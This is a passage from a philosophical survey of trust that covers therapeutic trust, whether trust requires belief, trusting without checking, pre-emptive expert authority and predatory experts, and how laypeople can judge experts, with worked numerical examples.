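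On this account, the parents should look at how the babysitter behaves once she knows they are relying on her. McGeer and Pettit distinguish two things the parents might learn. Her trustworthiness is *dependable* if she responds well in many kinds of situation, and *durable* if fear, bribes and other disruptions don't easily overcome it. Their example of an ability that is dependable but not durable is a strongman who can lift heavy weights almost anywhere but runs away from mice. A babysitter who takes every job seriously until a certain ex-boyfriend calls has the same weakness.

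The parents should also find out who else is counting on the babysitter because, as Jones points out, two people can rely on the same person to do incompatible things, so that she has to let one of them down. A trustee can help by being open about her limits. *Trust in Institutions and Governance*, which is concerned with how people tell the trustworthy from the untrustworthy, quotes Jones's description of "rich" trustworthiness. A richly trustworthy person reliably signals where others can count on her. A babysitter who admits that she wouldn't know what to do during an asthma attack gives the parents a reason to trust what she says about everything else.

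Much of the evidence for all three accounts comes from the same three sources, which Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, calls face, frame and file. Face is what people pick up from someone's expressions and gestures, frame is what they learn from seeing who associates with him, and file is the record of how he has behaved over time. The café owner who counted the baker's kept promises was using only the file. If she also wants to know why he keeps them, meeting him and seeing how his old friends treat him would help.

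### Deciding to trust

A person may also have reasons that concern the benefits of trusting. Teams work better when their members trust each other, and a teenager may be hurt if her parents don't trust her. Holton thinks that someone can trust for reasons like these. He describes a drama class in which a student stands in the middle of a circle with her eyes closed while the others spin her around. She then falls backwards for them to catch her. Just before she falls, it feels as though she is deciding whether to trust them, and Holton thinks she really is. She may be very unsure that they will catch her and still decide to trust them, perhaps for the good of the class. Holton concludes that trust doesn't require belief, because she can't decide to believe something for the good of the class.

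Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, replies that two things could be happening in that moment. The student could be deciding whether she believes the others will catch her. If she concludes that they will, she has what Hieronymi calls full-fledged trust. She may still be afraid, but she will regard her fear as irrational, like a fear of the dark. Alternatively, she may be unable to reach a conclusion and let herself fall because she thinks the risk is worth taking. Hieronymi calls this *entrusting* and considers it less than trust. The student's fear is then reasonable, and she can't talk herself out of it by thinking about how often people catch each other in this game.

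Hieronymi's first reason comes from an example in which a woman and a man agree to meet for dinner to plan an event. Later that day, she hears that all his friends are going to his favourite restaurant to celebrate a promotion. She doubts that he will keep their appointment, but decides to go anyway. He turns up, and she tells him about her doubts and her decision. Her doubts are likely to bother him more than her decision impresses him. Hieronymi admits that if he had stood the woman up several times before, we might well say that she had decided to trust him. But Hieronymi thinks we would say this only because, given his history, he could not reasonably expect any more.

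In her second case, a friend accused of a serious mistake denies making it and asks to be trusted. She wants her friends to believe her. If they merely acted as though she were innocent, they would be giving her the benefit of the doubt. The student in the circle can be in doubt and still decide whether to fall, but the friends have no comparable decision to make. Holton answers that they can decide to trust her to speak sincerely and will come to believe her as a result. Hieronymi thinks a rational person could not keep such a belief for long, because he would know that he formed it because he wanted to be supportive, and that this has no bearing on whether she made the mistake.

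Her argument can be put in four steps:

1. A person fully trusts someone to do something only if she believes that he will do it, and the weaker her belief, the less she trusts him.
2. A person can believe something only for reasons that she takes to bear on whether it is true.
3. The fact that it would be useful or good to trust him does not bear on whether he will do it.
4. So this fact can't be her reason for trusting him, and the more she has to lean on it, the less she trusts him.

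Most philosophers accept the second step, and Hieronymi has a good explanation of why it is true. To believe something is to settle the question of whether it is so. If someone offered a man £1,000 to believe that it rained in Lisbon on a certain day in 1750, he might be convinced that the belief was worth having, but that is a different question from whether it rained, and he still wouldn't believe that it did.

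The first step is more controversial. Hieronymi defends it by comparing two people who each tell a friend a secret. One is sure the friend will keep it, while the other has doubts but thinks friends should trust each other. If both friends talk, the first person seems to suffer the greater betrayal, because she has lost her faith in her friend as well as her secret. The second can console herself that she knew the risk. People also try to protect themselves from betrayal by telling themselves in advance that the other person will probably let them down, which would be pointless if their beliefs made no difference. Some of this may just be surprise, since any loss is worse when it is unexpected. Still, the friend's likely reaction also supports the first step. If he learned that the second person had told him her secret despite her doubts, he might well feel somewhat distrusted.

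The dispute is partly about what "trust" means. Hieronymi accepts that people also use the word more broadly, so that a person trusts to the extent that she risks betrayal. If a woman hands her life savings to a brother she barely believes in, she trusts him a great deal in this sense but very little in Hieronymi's.

Even if we set aside the word "trust", Coleman's rule helps separate reasons to rely on someone from evidence that he is reliable. The café owner stood to lose £40 and gain £10, so she needed to be at least 80% sure of the baker. Suppose a new baker has no record, and she puts his chance of delivering at 50%. She would also love to see a young business succeed, and values that at another £60 if he delivers. Her possible gain is now £70, so her threshold drops to 40/(40 + 70), or about 36%, and she places the order. The extra reason changed what she should do but not her estimate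 of his chance of delivering, and Hieronymi would say that she trusts him no more than before.

Kelsall makes a similar point with an example in which Sarah needs a cat sitter and thinks Tom and Anna are equally trustworthy. She asks Tom because he lives on her street. Convenience is her reason for relying on him, but it would be odd to say that she trusts him more than Anna.

Although Hieronymi thinks that trust comes in degrees, she denies that it rests on probabilities. Someone who believes the accused friend because she has told the truth 95% of the time is treating her like a good thermometer, an image Hieronymi takes from the philosopher Richard Moran. If the friend turned out to be lying, he would have misjudged an instrument, but she wouldn't have betrayed him. To trust her, he has to believe her because she is trustworthy. Even this isn't quite enough, since a trickster can believe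 that his victim is trustworthy and take advantage of it.

Hieronymi therefore offers a suggestion that she admits is sketchy. A woman who intends to go to a lecture at noon thinks about her reasons for going, such as that the speaker is a friend, and takes it for granted that she will act on them. She doesn't usually predict her attendance from her past record. Perhaps a trustor thinks about a trustee in much the same way. The trustor starts from the trustee's reasons, especially the fact that she is relying on him, and assumes in the background that he is competent and means well.

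This seems to describe accurately how trusting people think, but probabilities still matter. The background assumption may be false, and broken promises are evidence that it is. The café owner may think about the first baker's excellent reasons for delivering, but she should still notice that he has missed two Saturdays.

### Trusting people to make them trustworthy

Therapeutic trust, which H. J. N. Horsburgh described in 1960, is the hardest case for Hieronymi. In her terms, parents who leave their teenagers in charge of the house while half expecting a party are mostly entrusting. McGeer takes nearly the opposite view, that trust is *more* substantial when the evidence doesn't support it and the trustor goes ahead in hope. The trustor's hope can have a "galvanizing effect" on the trustees, who begin to see themselves as the trustor sees them and try to live up to that view.

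Kelsall objects with the case of Sam, whose wife Susan has had an affair. They decide to stay together, and Sam makes himself stop checking up on her, although he has serious doubts. If McGeer is right, Sam's trust is most substantial in those first weeks, when his doubts are worst. It seems more natural to say that he hardly trusts Susan at all and that his trust may slowly return if she is faithful. Kelsall cites studies in which betrayed partners said they had stayed for the sake of their families or their faith, or in the hope of forgiving later. They also took their urge to monitor their partner as a measure of how little they trusted them. This is good evidence about how people in Sam's position use the word "trust", though it doesn't show whether they were wise to stay.

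Kelsall reports Carter's (2022) reply, in *Therapeutic trust*, that a trustee in Susan's position might just as naturally say, "You trusted me without believing in me, so you must *really* have trusted me." Kelsall answers that Susan can be grateful to Sam for relying on her and also complain if, after years of fidelity, he still doesn't believe in her. That seems right, and it fits Hieronymi's view better than McGeer's.

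Whatever we call it, therapeutic trust raises a problem for the third step of Hieronymi's argument. If relying on someone can change what he does, the trustor's reliance may after all bear on whether he will come through.

Pettit explains how this could work by drawing on Adam Smith, who thought the desire for other people's good opinion was one of the most basic that human beings have. Someone who openly relies on another person shows that she thinks he is trustworthy, and she shows it more convincingly than by saying so, because she has put something at risk. If he lets her down, he will lose her good opinion, and perhaps that of anyone else who is watching. So even a man with no great loyalty or virtue has a new reason to behave well.

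Suppose a shopkeeper is thinking of leaving her new assistant, who has a conviction for theft, alone with the till. She could lose £400, and an afternoon off is worth £100 to her, so her threshold is 0.8. If he didn't realise she was counting on him, she would put the chance of his being honest at 0.7. If she told him she was trusting him, she would put it at 0.85. It is then reasonable for her to rely on him openly but not secretly.

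Hieronymi can accept all of this. The shopkeeper's 0.85 is an estimate of what the assistant will do, and it rests on how she thinks he responds to trust, not on how good it would be if he were honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly interprets McGeer as holding that there is evidence in favour of trusting someone who is likely to respond well.

The shopkeeper also needs reasons for her estimate of 0.85. She has some if the assistant knows she is relying on him, has worked hard to keep her respect before, and expects to go on working for her. Her trust is wishful if he plans to leave town next week, or if she has left him with the till three times and lost the money each time. It is also wishful if he is a compulsive gambler who hates himself every time he steals, since wanting her respect hasn't stopped him so far. Her trust is most clearly wishful if her estimate rises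 with how badly she wants the afternoon off.

Pettit's mechanism also requires the assistant to see her reliance as a sign of her good opinion. Pettit argued in 2004 that this rules out strangers who know each other only through the Internet. They have no face, frame or file to go on, so anyone who made a show of trusting such a stranger would look like a fool or a swindler. He allowed that technology might change this, and websites that display a seller's past sales now supply something like a file.

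The mechanism can also fail when people meet in person. If the assistant realises that the shopkeeper is trusting him only because he wants her good opinion, he will also realise that he doesn't have it. Pettit thinks this will rarely happen, because psychologists have found that people tend to attribute what others do to their character even when the situation explains it equally well. If he is right, the mechanism depends on a common mistake. Some philosophers would add that a shopkeeper who deliberately exploits her assistant's need for esteem is managing him, rather as Holton's swindler manages the widow, and not trusting him at all.

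Paul Faulkner goes further than Pettit. He thinks that a person can create the reason that justifies her trust by choosing to depend on someone and expecting her dependence to motivate him. This reason concerns what the trustee *ought* to do now that she depends on him, and isn't evidence of what he *will* do. Faulkner is right that dependence often gives the trustee a reason, but the trustor needs him to act on it. A widow who sends her savings to a swindler gives him an excellent reason to be honest, but he ignores it. That reason would justify her anger afterwards better than it justified her decision to send the money.

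### Trust and respect

Some philosophers think trust is valuable for what it expresses as well as for its results. *The Value of Trust* holds that when we trust someone we respect her as a person, whereas when we threaten or deceive her we treat her as a tool. *Trust as an intrinsic good, moral reason to trust* argues that trust is good in itself, apart from any material benefit, and concludes that people have a moral reason to trust. If Hieronymi is right, the value of trust can be a reason to act in trusting ways or to try to become more trusting, but it can't be anyone's reason for trusting a particular person to do a particular thing.

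In *Full-Blooded Trust as a Respectful Attitude*, Morin-Martel (2026) reaches a conclusion close to Hieronymi's through a different argument. Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect in 1977. *Recognition respect* is what we owe to everyone as a person, including a defendant we think is guilty. *Appraisal respect* is a good opinion of someone's character or conduct, and people have to earn it. Morin-Martel argues that trust always conveys appraisal respect when the trustor believes that the trustee is trustworthy, and that therapeutic trust lacks it. A carefree surfer who lets strangers watch his belongings just so he doesn't have to worry isn't expressing a good opinion of the strangers. But a woman whose close friend won't confide in her feels that the friend has misjudged her.

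Morin-Martel also describes a man who trusts his sister to look after their ageing parents because he thinks women are naturally kind and patient. He has a high opinion of her as a carer, but he never asks whether she wants to do it. His trust conveys appraisal respect but is still disrespectful, so even trust based on a sincere belief can be morally flawed.

If Morin-Martel is right, nobody can trust a person just to show her this kind of respect, because the respect depends on already thinking well of her. This also makes Pettit's mechanism look more like deception, since the shopkeeper's assistant is honest because he thinks she has a good opinion of him, which she doesn't have yet. McGeer's hopeful trust may avoid this problem, since the shopkeeper could honestly tell him that she isn't sure of him but thinks he can do it. Whether people respond as well to honest hope as to apparent confidence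 is an empirical question.

### Whether trustors must be able to state their grounds

So far the trustor has known her reasons. *Internalists* think her trust is justified only if she has access to her reasons. Hardin seems to be one, since he thinks a trustor needs reasons for her estimate and for any change she makes to it. *Externalists* think it is enough that her trust comes from a reliable process, meaning one that usually produces correct judgments of people, whether or not she knows it is reliable.

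Internalism is most plausible when a lot is at stake. A father who leaves his baby with a new carer should be able to give some reason for trusting her. But people often trust well without being able to say why. They respond to posture, tone of voice and years of experience with others. Some reasons even stop supporting trust once the trustor has them clearly in mind. This may happen with the shopkeeper's interest in her assistant's need for esteem. And someone who insists on examining all her reasons for trusting a person may end up merely relying on him.

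Externalists can easily explain why unreflective trust is often justified. (Baier's test for whether a trusting relationship is morally sound also depends on what sustains the trust, not on what the trustor can say for it.) But imagine two landladies with thirty years' experience who each judge a tenant within five minutes. One has learned, without realising it, to pick up signs that a person is hiding something. The other warms to people who share her accent. Both are equally confident, and neither can explain her judgements. Externalists can say that only the first landlady's trust is justified, which seems right, but this doesn't help the second, who can't tell that hers isn't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a theory that doesn't require people to reflect on their reasons does little to encourage them to correct for prejudice.

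Some philosophers of testimony take a position in between, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* calls the inheritance model. A patient who believes her doctor's diagnosis inherits the doctor's evidence for it, even if she doesn't know what the blood test measured. But she needs reasons of her own to think the doctor is sincere and knows what he is talking about.

Something similar seems sensible for trust in general. The landladies don't need to list the cues they respond to, but they should have some reason to think their hunches are good, which they can get from their rent books. If a landlady felt sure of 60 tenants and 57 of them paid on time, she has decent grounds for trusting the next person she feels sure of. She can't learn from the rent book whether she was right about the people she turned away, because they never had the chance to pay. To find out,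 she would have to let a few rooms to people she has doubts about.

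## Trusting without checking

A landlady who inspects a rented room every week will learn a lot about how the tenant treats it, but he may fairly complain that she doesn't trust him. His complaint is puzzling if trust should follow the evidence, because she is only collecting more evidence. Some philosophers conclude that part of trusting someone is not checking on them. If they are right, they also need to explain how a sensible person can avoid being cheated without checking.

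### Why checking can reduce trust

Baier compared trust to "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy beforehand (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The economist Partha Dasgupta wrote in 1988 that trust matters when people must choose what to do before they can monitor what others do. Parents who could watch the babysitter on a camera all evening from the flat next door would have little need to trust her. The social theorist Jon Elster described trust as lowering one's guard. On his view, someone who trusts others takes no precautions against them, even though their dishonesty or incompetence could harm her. Parents who install the camera have therefore not lowered their guard, even if they think highly of the babysitter.

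Dasgupta's remark suggests that monitoring makes trust unnecessary, whereas Baier thinks it can destroy trust that already exists. Suppose a wife reads her husband's messages and finds nothing wrong. This evidence should make her trust him more, but she may wonder what he deleted, and it will seem natural to look again next week. If he finds out, he will probably be hurt. He will also have less reason to protect his reputation with her, since she evidently already distrusts him. Checking can make the evidence less reliable too, because once he knows that she reads his messages, innocent ones are a poor guide to what he does unobserved.

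Nobody thinks a single glance ends trust, but it is hard to say how much checking is too much. Carter distinguishes precautions that make betrayal less likely from precautions that limit the harm it would do. This distinction explains why parents can insure the car and still trust their teenager, whereas a woman who secretly follows a driver home does not trust him. But it gets some cases wrong. In many shops two people count the till every night, which makes theft less likely, but a cashier has no reason to feel distrusted because the same rule applies to everyone, including the owner's son. And a man who quietly moves the family savings into his own name whenever his wife goes away only limits what she could take, but he clearly doesn't trust her.

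Whether checking is compatible with trust seems to depend on whether the trustor checks because she is wondering about this particular person, not on how often she checks. A landlady who inspects every room twice a year can trust all her tenants, but if she starts dropping in on just one of them, she has begun to doubt him.

### Trust as a disposition not to question

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, makes this kind of wondering central to his account. He says that to trust someone or something to do a thing is to have an attitude of not questioning that they will do it. He accepts that people also trust in the ways that Baier, Hawley and Jones describe. But he thinks that much everyday trust is unquestioning, and that people can trust objects as well as each other in this way.

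Someone walking on a pavement usually doesn't think about the ground. If she has to cross a muddy field full of gopher holes, she checks the ground before each step. She relies on the ground in both places, since she has to stand somewhere, but she trusts only the pavement.

Nguyen's other main example is a climbing rope. A novice may have read that modern ropes don't break in normal use, and she may have chosen a careful belayer (the person who manages the other end of the rope). Halfway up the wall, she is relying on both of them for her life, yet she can't stop worrying. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner treats this worry by having novices climb a little above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly until they are bored, then do the same from a little higher. The novices already had plenty of evidence about the rope, but through practice they learn to stop thinking about it, so they can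 give all their attention to the climb.

This attitude consists of two dispositions. An experienced climber immediately accepts that the rope will hold, and she tends to brush aside questions about whether to accept it. Nguyen takes the model from Holton's work on willpower. Someone who resolves to run every morning intends to run, and also intends not to let drizzle or a warm bed change her mind. At six o'clock she isn't supposed to weigh the drizzle and find that it matters less than her health. She is supposed not to start weighing at all. The climber likewise doesn't think about the rope and discount the evidence against it. (In Lara Buchak's account of faith, by contrast, people commit themselves to ignoring counter-evidence while they deliberate.)

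A person can trust something and still ask general questions about it. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who studies how unreliable human memory is and admits that her own is no better. She still trusts her memory if she acts without hesitation on what she remembers about breakfast or the time of her doctor's appointment.

Unquestioning trust need not be blind or permanent. The climber may have tested the rope carefully before she stopped testing it. Her disposition not to question it can be stronger or weaker, so this kind of trust comes in degrees. People can also question what they trust on one occasion without losing this disposition. A man who relies on a friend for film trivia may have good reason to think she is wrong about who appeared in one film. He will question her about that film and still believe her about others. He loses his trust only when he loses the general disposition,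 so that any small doubt makes him check.

Nguyen lost his trust in other drivers after one of them swerved across a country highway and hit him head-on. He still relied on them just as much, and he would have given the same estimate of how considerate the average driver was, but he could no longer stop watching them. This shows how an unquestioning attitude differs from an estimate. It also shows a weakness of the attitude, since a single crash is very little evidence about drivers in general. People can lose the attitude when the evidence has barely changed, and presumably they can also keep it long after they should have lost it.

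Nguyen argues that people can't avoid these risks by questioning everything, because they have too little attention. He and his wife keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it. If he stopped to work out who had added the onions and whether she had miscounted, the list would save him no effort. People rely on their own memories in the same way. Nobody can hold every step of a long calculation in mind at once, so people have to use their earlier results without working them out again. But when nobody checks the list, a mistake on it leads to a wrong purchase. In Nguyen's view, removing checks creates both the efficiency and the danger.

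Many philosophers will object that we can trust only people, because only people can betray us. Nguyen replies that earthquake survivors speak of being betrayed by the ground, and that people feel something similar when their memory or their hands begin to fail. He suggests that we feel betrayed when something we had made part of our own functioning stops working with the rest. This would explain why we feel betrayed by a car whose steering fails but only annoyed by a bookshelf that collapses.

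Whether or not this is literally betrayal, the attitude Nguyen describes is clearly real and different from confidence. But it doesn't seem to be enough for trust between people. Holton's swindler might never think to question the widow's generosity, yet it would be odd to say that he trusts her. Nguyen can reply that the swindler trusts her only in the way a climber trusts a rope.

### Reasons that replace other reasons

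The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, writing about authority, gives one answer to the question of when unquestioning trust is justified. Suppose two neighbours disagree about a fence and ask an arbitrator to decide. She listens to both and rules for one. If the loser then weighs her ruling against his original arguments, he defeats the purpose of asking her. He also counts his arguments twice, because she already took them into account in her ruling. Raz calls the ruling a *pre-emptive reason*, a reason that replaces a person's own weighing of the matter instead of being added to it. He thinks people should normally accept an authority if following it, rather than their own judgement, would help them act better on the reasons that apply to them.

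Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief in 2012. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) explains her view clearly but rejects it as "Hobbesian". On her view, when a person realises that an authority on some subject believes something, the person should believe it too. The authority's belief should replace all the person's previous reasons for and against.

Arnon Keren uses pre-emptive reasons to explain trust itself. On his account, someone who trusts a babysitter treats her trustworthiness as a reason not to take precautions against her, and this reason replaces weighing each precaution on its merits. The difference is important because many precautions take almost no effort. A phone call at nine o'clock might prevent a disaster, and so might another at half past. If the parents considered each call separately, they could easily spend the evening on the phone.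 Parents who trust the babysitter in Keren's sense don't consider the calls, which fits Elster's description of lowering one's guard.

### When a layperson disagrees with an expert

Simple arithmetic provides a good argument for something close to pre-emption, even though pre-emption may sound like servility. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, and a layperson 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the layperson is no more likely to be wrong when the expert is. Out of 1,000 questions, we should expect the following.

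| | Layperson right | Layperson wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 665 | 285 |
| Expert wrong | 35 | 15 |

The expert and the layperson disagree about 320 questions (32% of the total), and the expert is right about 285 of those (89%). A layperson who always defers gets 950 answers right. If she always overrides the expert when they disagree, she gets 700. If she overrides the expert in a random tenth of their disagreements, she expects to lose about 28 correct answers and gain about 4.

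Overriding the expert only when she feels certain will help only if she is right more than 95% of the time in those cases. If she is right 90% of the time, for example, the expert will be right in about two thirds of their disagreements on those questions.

Feelings of certainty are often unreliable. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* illustrates this with the Monty Hall puzzle. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with no car behind it and offers to let her switch to the remaining one. In studies, about 85% of people keep their first door, and the two closed doors seem to them equally likely to hide the car. In fact, switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. A person who rejected any expert advice that seemed obviously false would therefore reject the correct advice to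 switch.

But the arithmetic does not support the strictest form of pre-emption. If the layperson agrees with the expert, the chance that the expert is right rises from 95% to about 98%, and if she disagrees, it falls to 89%. So her own opinion is still evidence, and it could affect what she should do. A patient who needs to be 92% sure before having an operation should go ahead if she agrees with the surgeon, but get a second opinion if she doesn't. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, argue that pre-emption is false on reasonable assumptions about reliability.

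Grundmann offers the good reply that experts have usually considered a layperson's evidence already. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests that they are. But Einstein had everyday experience too, and he understood much better what it showed. If Sara adjusts her confidence for her own experience, she either counts it twice or weighs it worse than he did. Either way, she moves away from a judgement that she has good reason to think is better than hers.

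This amounts to denying that the errors are independent. Suppose the layperson's opinion is a poor copy of the expert's. She considers some of the same evidence, handles it clumsily, and reaches the expert's answer 72% of the time, whether or not the expert is right. She will still be right about 70% of the time. But the expert is right in 95% of their disagreements, the same rate as when they agree, so her dissent carries no information about whether the expert is right.

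A layperson should therefore give weight to her own view only if she may know something the expert doesn't. A patient who stopped taking her tablets last week, and hasn't told her doctor, has good reason to doubt his explanation of her symptoms. Grundmann accepts this, and thinks pre-emption applies only when the layperson has no reason to believe that she has relevant evidence of her own, that the expert has strayed outside his field, or that the evidence rationally permits more than one answer.

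How much more reliable one person is than the other also matters. Grundmann considers the objection that if either Philippa Foot or Bernard Williams had been slightly more reliable about ethics, the other would have had to give up arguing. If one philosopher is right 72% of the time and the other 70%, again with independent errors, the better one is right in only 52% of their disagreements, so deferring would gain very little and philosophy would lose a good debate. Grundmann answers that such people usually have arguments they haven't yet shared, so the conditions for pre-emption aren't met. But he does think the less reliable one should defer once they have shared everything, and a difference of two percentage points is a weak reason to require that.

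### The predatory expert

Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells his patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski thinks the patient can refuse to believe him, because his advice is outrageous enough for her to stop treating him as an authority. Grundmann objects that if the doctor's judgement really replaces the patient's medical reasons, she can't use them to show that he is wrong. He compares her to a man who sees some widgets that look red and then learns that a red light is shining on them. Their looking red no longer supports his belief that they are red, and looking harder won't help. He would need a different kind of evidence, such as a colleague's testimony that the person who told him about the light was lying.

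Jennifer Lackey, who prefers to think of experts as advisers, had used outrageous advice as an objection to the whole idea of pre-emption. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, she raises the more troubling problem of predatory experts. Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, describes them as competent people who use their standing as cover for preying on others. He distinguishes them from quacks, who wrongly think they are competent, and charlatans, who believe or know that they aren't.

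Suppose a doctor touches a patient improperly and tells her that it is part of the treatment. She feels that something is wrong, but he knows far more about medicine than she does and has cured her before. If his word pre-empts her own reasons, meaning that it replaces all of them, she has to conclude that the treatment is legitimate. She then can't use her own judgment when she most needs it.

In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of pre-emption that is better able to answer this. They think an expert's belief undercuts a layperson's evidence because it gives her reason to think that someone has already evaluated that evidence better than she could. This works only while she has reason to regard him as an honest expert, and evidence about him still counts. The patient doesn't need medical knowledge to be suspicious when her doctor asks her not to mention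 the treatment to her parents or sends the nurse out of the room. Grundmann adds that some of what patients know lies outside a doctor's expertise. If a doctor says that his patient isn't in pain, she can reject this because she knows about her pain by introspection and he doesn't. Hexsel also argues that a restricted version of pre-emption doesn't leave people at the mercy of predatory authorities.

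This reply answers the charge that pre-emption requires the patient to ignore every warning sign, but it is less reassuring about patients who see none. Grundmann thinks that most people could reject the advice about 4,000 pills because they would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors ever gave them. But he concedes that in an isolated community with no access to other medical opinion, it could be rational to believe the doctor. He says that this is what it means for rational belief to be fallible. That is a fair point about rationality, but predators often choose people who are isolated or make them so. A fourteen-year-old athlete who has only ever seen one team doctor is already in nearly the same position as a patient in Grundmann's isolated community.

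Predators can also prepare their victims for warnings. Endre Begby, in *Evidential Preemption*, calls this "epistemic grooming". (His term "evidential preemption" is unrelated to Zagzebski's theory.) Suppose the patient would expect another doctor to condemn the treatment 90% of the time if it were bogus, but only 5% of the time if it were legitimate. A condemnation would then be 18 times more likely if the treatment were bogus than if it were legitimate. But suppose her own doctor has already told her that most of his colleagues haven't caught up with his methods and will be shocked. She may now expect a condemnation 60% of the time even if the treatment is legitimate. The ratio falls from 18 to 1.5, so the most useful warning she could get is now only weak evidence. Begby points out that people can also give such advance warnings honestly, to guide others through confusing evidence. A good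 doctor may need to tell a patient that she will read frightening nonsense about vaccines. But he has no reason to discourage her from asking other doctors.

Some critics think the weaker versions of pre-emption give up too much or too little. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* objects that some of them still can't explain how a layperson could rationally go on disagreeing with an authority. In the more recent book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, Grundmann still defends pre-emption but insists that laypeople can scrutinise experts. Much then depends on how well laypeople can do this.

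### How a layperson can judge an expert

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that even experts cannot avoid this kind of dependence. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. No one person could have done the experiment. Hardwig concluded that a person can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to believe that someone else has it. A person who insisted on thinking everything through for herself would end up with fewer and worse beliefs. Nguyen observes that the dependence extends further, since a patient who relies on her doctor also relies on the researchers he has read, and on the statisticians and instrument makers they relied on.

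But Hardwig's patient still needs a good reason to believe that her doctor has the evidence. Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice could find such a reason, especially when two experts disagree. Suppose one surgeon tells a woman she needs back surgery, and another tells her it would be a mistake. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use to decide between them.

She can listen to the two surgeons' arguments. She probably can't judge their medical claims, but she can notice whether one answers the other's objections while the other just repeats himself. This is weak evidence, since quick answers may only show that a surgeon is good at debating. Grundmann would add that she can spot contradictions, because that requires logic rather than surgical knowledge.

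She can also find out what other surgeons think. Goldman warns that the number who agree means little if they all follow the same guru, because a disciple who would agree with his teacher whether or not the teacher was right adds nothing to the teacher's opinion. But independent opinions add up quickly. In the earlier case, an expert who is right 95% of the time outweighs three laypeople who are each right 70% of the time and all disagree with her, but four would outweigh her. This assumes that the four made up their minds separately, which people who read the same newspaper usually haven't done.

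Qualifications and professional reputation are a third kind of evidence, since they show what other experts think of the surgeon's competence. A fourth is evidence of bias. If the surgeon who recommends the operation owns a share in the clinic, his recommendation is weaker evidence that the patient needs it, because he might well have made it even if she didn't.

Goldman thinks the remaining kind, an expert's track record, may be the novice's best guide. She would seem to need the expert's knowledge to tell whether he had been right, but Goldman answers that many claims become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can work out that there will be an eclipse on a certain day a century from now, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. The woman can ask how many of the surgeon's patients were walking without pain a year later. She should also ask how ill they were to begin with,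 since a surgeon who takes only easy cases will have good results.

This evidence should help her avoid quacks and charlatans, but much of it is useless against a predatory expert, who is well qualified and does cure people. To catch him, she needs evidence about his motives or reports from other doctors and patients, so it matters a great deal whether he can keep those people away from her.

### Checking the source instead of every claim

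Nguyen, Keren and Grundmann write about different subjects, but their accounts fit together fairly well. Each allows a trustor to stop checking particular claims or actions while staying open to evidence about the person or thing she trusts. For example, a patient may take the tablets her doctor prescribes without looking up each one, but she would reconsider her trust in him if she learned that a drug company was paying him.

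Nguyen's account seems to leave less room for this, because he thinks a trustor is also disposed to brush questions aside. But he says strong enough reasons can overcome this disposition. The two-level structure requires the disposition to be selective. A climber should brush aside the thought that ropes sometimes break, which is no more worrying today than it was yesterday. But if she sees that her rope's sheath is torn, she should stop and inspect it.

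People can stay open in this way without constant vigilance. Parents who never ring the babysitter can still leave their number with the neighbours. People can also arrange checks in advance, so that nobody has to feel suspicious first. Suppose a bookkeeper handles 500 invoices a year and her employer examines 60 of them at random. If she falsifies 5% of the invoices, he has about a 96% chance of finding at least one, even though he leaves most of her work unchecked. If he does the same with every bookkeeper, she has no reason to take offence. But if she steals everything through one large false invoice, he has only a 12% chance of finding it, so he would do better to ask for a second signature on all the largest payments.

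How much evidence it should take for a trustor to reconsider depends on what they stand to lose. If the parents would rush home at any piece of gossip, they have gained little by not ringing, but they are barely protected if they would act only on a confession. It seems reasonable to respond to weaker signs when the possible harm is serious and can't be undone. The signs also need to come from a source the trustee doesn't control. The retired teacher received reassuring statements about her savings for ten years, but the adviser who was stealing the money had written all of them.

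A claim can itself be a sign that its source has made a mistake. Raz pointed out that a clear mistake need not be a large one. Suppose an accountant adds up thirty bills, all but one in whole pounds, and gives the total in whole pounds. His client can see at once that the total is wrong, though perhaps only by a few pence. If it were wrong by £3,000, she might have to add up all thirty bills to find out.

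## Trusting a person rather than trusting someone to do something

A patient who doesn't look up each of her tablets seems to trust the doctor himself, not just each prescription. Some philosophers think that trusting a person just is trusting him to do various things. Others think that people trust someone to do things because they already trust him. Which view is right affects what total trust could be. On the first view, trust with unlimited scope would mean trusting someone to do everything, and hardly anyone trusts a spouse to land a plane. On the second, a wife might trust her husband completely without trusting him to do that.

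### "I trust my lawyer"

Hardin, Hawley and Hieronymi all start from three-place trust, in which one person trusts another to do something. As Kirton points out in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust* (2018), people tend to trust others to do things those others are competent at, for example a midwife to help during a birth or a music journalist to recommend records. They also need to think the other person is willing to do what they are trusted to do, because a jaded journalist with excellent taste may praise whatever the big labels pay her to praise.

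But people often say "I trust her" without saying what they trust her to do. If a man who is being sued says that he trusts his lawyer, listeners understand that he trusts her to prepare the case properly, be honest about his chances and keep his secrets. They don't take him to mean that he trusts her with unrelated tasks, such as looking after his dog. On the three-place view, his remark is shorthand. It leaves out what he trusts her to do, just as "I've eaten" leaves out what was eaten, and listeners can usually work out the missing part from the context.

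Hawley uses a general formula to fill in what the speaker leaves out. In a line Faulkner quotes, she describes two-place trust as relying on someone "to fulfil whatever commitments she may have". This works well for lawyers, whose commitments to their clients are fairly clear, but less well for old friends, who have rarely discussed what they are committed to.

### Trusting the person first

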